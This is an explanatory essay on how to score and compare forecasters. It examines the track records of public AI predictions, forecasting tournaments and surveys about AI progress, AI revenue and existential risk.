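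It is better to compare forecasters on the same questions. If they answered different ones, it helps to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on that question, so that a 99% forecast of sunrise earns nothing if everybody else said 99% too. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) uses a more elaborate version that adjusts each Brier score for the question's estimated difficulty. Such adjustments work less well when forecasters have few questions in common. If two forecasters share none, the comparison depends entirely on other people who answered some of each forecaster's questions.

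### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. If only first place wins a prize, they want to beat everyone else instead. Suppose that six independent events each have a 90% chance, and your rival forecasts 90% for each. If you say 95%, your expected Brier score is slightly worse, 0.0925 instead of 0.09. But you finish ahead if all six events happen, which has a 53% chance.

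The temptation grows towards the end of a contest, when, MacKay explains, players in second or third place can gain by switching to more extreme forecasts and hoping for luck. When he was leading in 2010, he made his last few forecasts more cautious. They were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the player in second place had been copying, so the gap between the two players could hardly change. After his department switched to the logarithmic score, some players staked everything on the last matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

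MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the contest starts and making any reward proportional to the score. Early collection prevents late gambles, but with a single prize, bold forecasts from the start can still improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Outside tournaments, a pundit who becomes famous for one spectacular hit and suffers little for misses is also, in effect, competing for a single prize.

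### Whether good forecasters stay good

Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average on new questions, while skilled ones should stay ahead. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested this with 743 volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. They made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

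After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered an average of about 15 of those questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions through the end of the two years. If the early differences had been pure luck, the gap would have disappeared. But part of the gap may come from working conditions. The researchers had assigned some people to teams and trained some, both of which improved accuracy, and many people kept the same arrangement in both years.

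The top 2% of forecasters each year were called *superforecasters*. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year on hundreds of new questions. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If success were pure luck, only about 2% would have. But the organisers had put the superforecasters in elite teams where they could share information, so their later results reflect their teammates' help as well as their own ability.

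For forecasters in general, Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report lower correlations from the same project, 0.37 and 0.44, between people's rankings in successive seasons. In the project's prediction markets, which ranked participants by their trading earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. With a correlation of 0.4, someone well above average one year will, on average, keep roughly 40% of that lead the next. Skill therefore persists, but a single year's ranking exaggerates the differences between people. Most of the questions concerned events less than a year away, so these results are weak evidence about longer-range forecasts, including many about AI.

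Some of the lasting advantage comes from hard work. A participant replying to *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* pointed out that the best performers kept checking the news and revising their forecasts, while many others let theirs go stale. The diligent forecasters sometimes updated after the outcome was known but before the question closed, which made a fairly large improvement to their scores. Such diligence isn't luck, and it is a good reason to trust a superforecaster who will follow a question for months, though a weaker reason to trust a figure the same person gives once in an interview and never revises.

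## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI are remarks in interviews or social media posts that give no probability and often no clear test of success. A few people have made such remarks often enough, or with firm enough dates, that others can check them.

### Dates that move and dates that stay

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure", as Taylor records in *2025 in AI predictions*, one of her yearly collections of AI forecasts. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the first and last of these remarks and complained that Musk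 had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027.

This is nearly a fixed-horizon forecast. About 28 months passed between the first remark and the last, and the deadline moved back 24 months. The wording changed a little, since the 2026 version leaves out physical work. If AI reaches this level in 2027, Musk will have a hit, much as Banerji's pundit eventually gets a recession.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times. In 2024 an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not respond to either of Marcus's offers. Marcus would very probably have won the 2024 bet, but he had the easy side, as Finley did when he forecast "no tornado". If an event is certain to happen within 20 years and equally likely in each year,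 a forecast of "not next year" has a 95% chance of being right.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. Because he has kept the date fixed, a success would count for more than one of Musk's. Not all of his dates have held up. Luu, a programmer who reviews forecasters' records, writes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on one set of predictions, but Luu checked the same set and got 7%. A gap that wide must come from the grading, mostly from how generously each grader treats vague or late predictions. Neither percentage accounts for how hard the predictions were.

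### A sceptic's deadlines

Luu's main subject is Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini was so unrealistic that the chief executive should have been fired. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more of Luu's examples. Zitron thought it implausible that the coding company Cursor would sell for as much as $10 billion, and it sold for $60 billion. He expected the AI bubble to pop "No later than Q2 2026", but in November Lamont was still debating whether there was a bubble.

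Luu had seen a damning Reddit list of Zitron's predictions and suspected that its compiler might have picked the worst ones. He therefore had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read the posts it linked to. He then removed the predictions that nobody could prove wrong and some that were almost bound to come true. For example, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit list counted this as a failed prediction of collapse, although OpenAI did raise the money. Luu left it out because a company whose costs exceed its revenue has hardly any other choice. That seems fair, and it also keeps easy predictions from inflating Zitron's score. The predictions still aren't a random sample, and Luu expects that his review contains several errors.

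Zitron attached no probabilities to these claims, so someone has to guess them to compute a Brier score. Luu reads the strongest wording as at least 99.9999% confidence. That wording is an insult, which is weak evidence of such high confidence, but even at 90% each failed claim would score 0.81, as bad as the alarmist's false alarms.

Zitron's supporters often reply that he isn't wrong, "he's just early". This could be true of a crash, but nobody can test it without a deadline. Zitron has since written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions after that. The defence can't apply to Zitron's repeated claims in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further, because the models already have.

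Zitron's financial argument still needs an answer, as Roubini's did. A reader Tsai quotes agrees with Zitron that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to pay for the computing they have ordered, because customers can switch to cheaper open models.

### Eric Schmidt's mathematicians

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make remarkable progress in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Taylor quotes a remark Schmidt made that year, perhaps the same one, in which he called it "likely in my opinion" that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge "in the next one year" and world-class AI programmers within one or two years.

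Few specialists expected AI to solve major open mathematical problems so soon. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model settled a problem in July 2026 that had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. That September, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

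People can disagree about whether a system that settles one old problem is a "world-class mathematician", and the Millennium solution arrived about two months after Schmidt's one-year deadline. On any reasonable reading, he was still far closer than the researchers. How strongly this suggests skill depends on whom we compare him with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-informed forecaster had a 30% chance of making this prediction in July 2025, an ordinary researcher 2%, and someone who always announces a breakthrough within a year 100%. The likelihood ratio for being well informed is then 15 against the ordinary researcher, but only 0.3 against the perennial optimist.

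Many people made optimistic forecasts, and with enough of them naming different years, somebody was likely to name the right one. Taylor's collection includes Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. In Schmidt's favour, he singled out mathematics and programming, where progress has been very fast, instead of promising that AI would soon do everything. His programming prediction has until 2027 to come true, and judging him fairly would also require looking at his other forecasts.

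Marcus should be judged the same way. "Pure fantasy" was a bad miss, but he also predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor marks that prediction correct.

Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving Millennium problems. He has changed his view accordingly, and is exasperated by people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do this and who promise to reconsider after the next breakthrough instead. Changing the test after AI has passed it has much the same effect as postponing a deadline after it has expired, because either way the forecast can never be proved wrong.

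### A tournament with set questions

Famous remarks reach us because somebody found them worth repeating. A tournament avoids this selection by asking everyone the same questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast and debated in four stages over several months, with incentives both for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

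By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

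| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by a wide margin. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same surge in the ability of language models lifted all four results, so the evidence is closer to one good forecast than to four.

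The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts therefore look better on AI alone and the superforecasters on climate technology alone, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate.

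Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The "no change" formula, which is much like a stopped clock, did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and probably beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend formula.

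### Why some samples are too slow and others too fast

Later forecasts missed in the same direction. LEAP, a panel also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

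Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel and still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. He put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. One of his explanations is that, after progress sped up in 2024, he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge in early 2025, because nobody could yet tell whether the faster trend would last. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

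Another group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
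| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these respondents had come through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, a site about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They were far from representative of the public, yet their median forecasts on benchmarks were mostly close, and they still underestimated revenue by half. The same respondents would have looked gullible if AI had stalled in 2025, so one year of rapid progress cannot show whether they follow the evidence or simply expect rapid progress regardless. They overestimated public concern and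 scores on SWE-bench Verified, which is mild evidence that they were not just favouring high numbers that happened to come true.

Taylor found the opposite error. She graded twelve public predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten wrong or probably wrong. In nine of those ten, the forecasters expected too much too soon. One said an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model Taylor lists scored 37.2%.

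Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. Someone who expects modest progress next year rarely posts about it, and few people would share the post. The tournament and LEAP questioned people who would otherwise have said nothing. The subjects also differed. Replacing half of all office workers is a far bolder prediction than a rise in a test score. So it can be true that most people who answered set questions expected too little of AI, even though the most vocal forecasters expected too much.

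A deadline can also hide how close a wrong forecast was. OpenAI's Millennium solution came about nine months after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the median researcher's date. On a yes-or-no question about 2025, McLau scores badly and the researchers score well. Asking for probabilities for several years is better, because a miss of months then lowers a forecaster's score less than a miss of decades.

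### Thirty-five claims from one essay

Daniel Kokotajlo, who compiled the figures on superforecasters quoted earlier, published an essay in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in some detail, which makes it a much better test than one famous remark. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
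|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals here are sums of the yearly figures, because the published total line has a small mistake. The share of fully correct claims falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when forecasts reach further ahead. Kokotajlo wrote a year before ChatGPT came out. The grader was most impressed by his claims that AI revenue would cover training costs within about a year and that the largest models would stop growing much in 2024. He wrongly predicted that chatbots would have captured most of their users by then and that the hype would be fading.

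A count of 19 out of 35 means little until we know how hard the claims were. The grader rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go by, and every wrong claim rated at least 3. That is encouraging, but the ratings came from one person who spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and already knew the outcomes. The claims also belong to one story, so they don't amount to 35 independent tests, and an essay that had aged badly might never have been graded.

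In 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon becomes superhuman. Todd cites their own estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its most dramatic claims concern later dates. Being nearly right about the pace so far makes the scenario's next step more believable, but it is not evidence about whether people would keep control of superhuman AI.

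### From benchmarks to politics and extinction

Accuracy on one subject is a decent reason to trust a forecaster somewhat on another. Superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of varied questions, and checking base rates or revising a forecast when the news changes should help on almost any topic. But AI progress was new to many of them, and they predicted it less accurately than the experts did.

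A forecaster can be more accurate on some subjects than on others. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* found that Kokotajlo was generally better on technical claims than on effects on society, and his account of 2024 mentions "Harris' election", which did not happen. The people in Epoch AI's survey also did better on benchmarks than on revenue or public opinion. A good record on benchmarks is a weak reason to trust someone's views on an election or a war.

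The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so for now neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. With so few questions, luck must have affected how individuals ranked, and the comparison could have missed a modest link. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass us by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

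In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The fast progress since 2022 is a good reason to raise the sceptics' figure if they thought that powerful AI was a long way off. But if they thought that people would manage to control even very powerful AI, faster progress on benchmarks doesn't affect most of their argument.

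Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and the worried group gave 80%, so that result would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by 167 to 1, but people might not survive to compare the forecasts. The 22 participants therefore looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds most. The 2022 tournament has a few questions of that kind, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, will say by 2030 that AI with general human-level abilities exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly.
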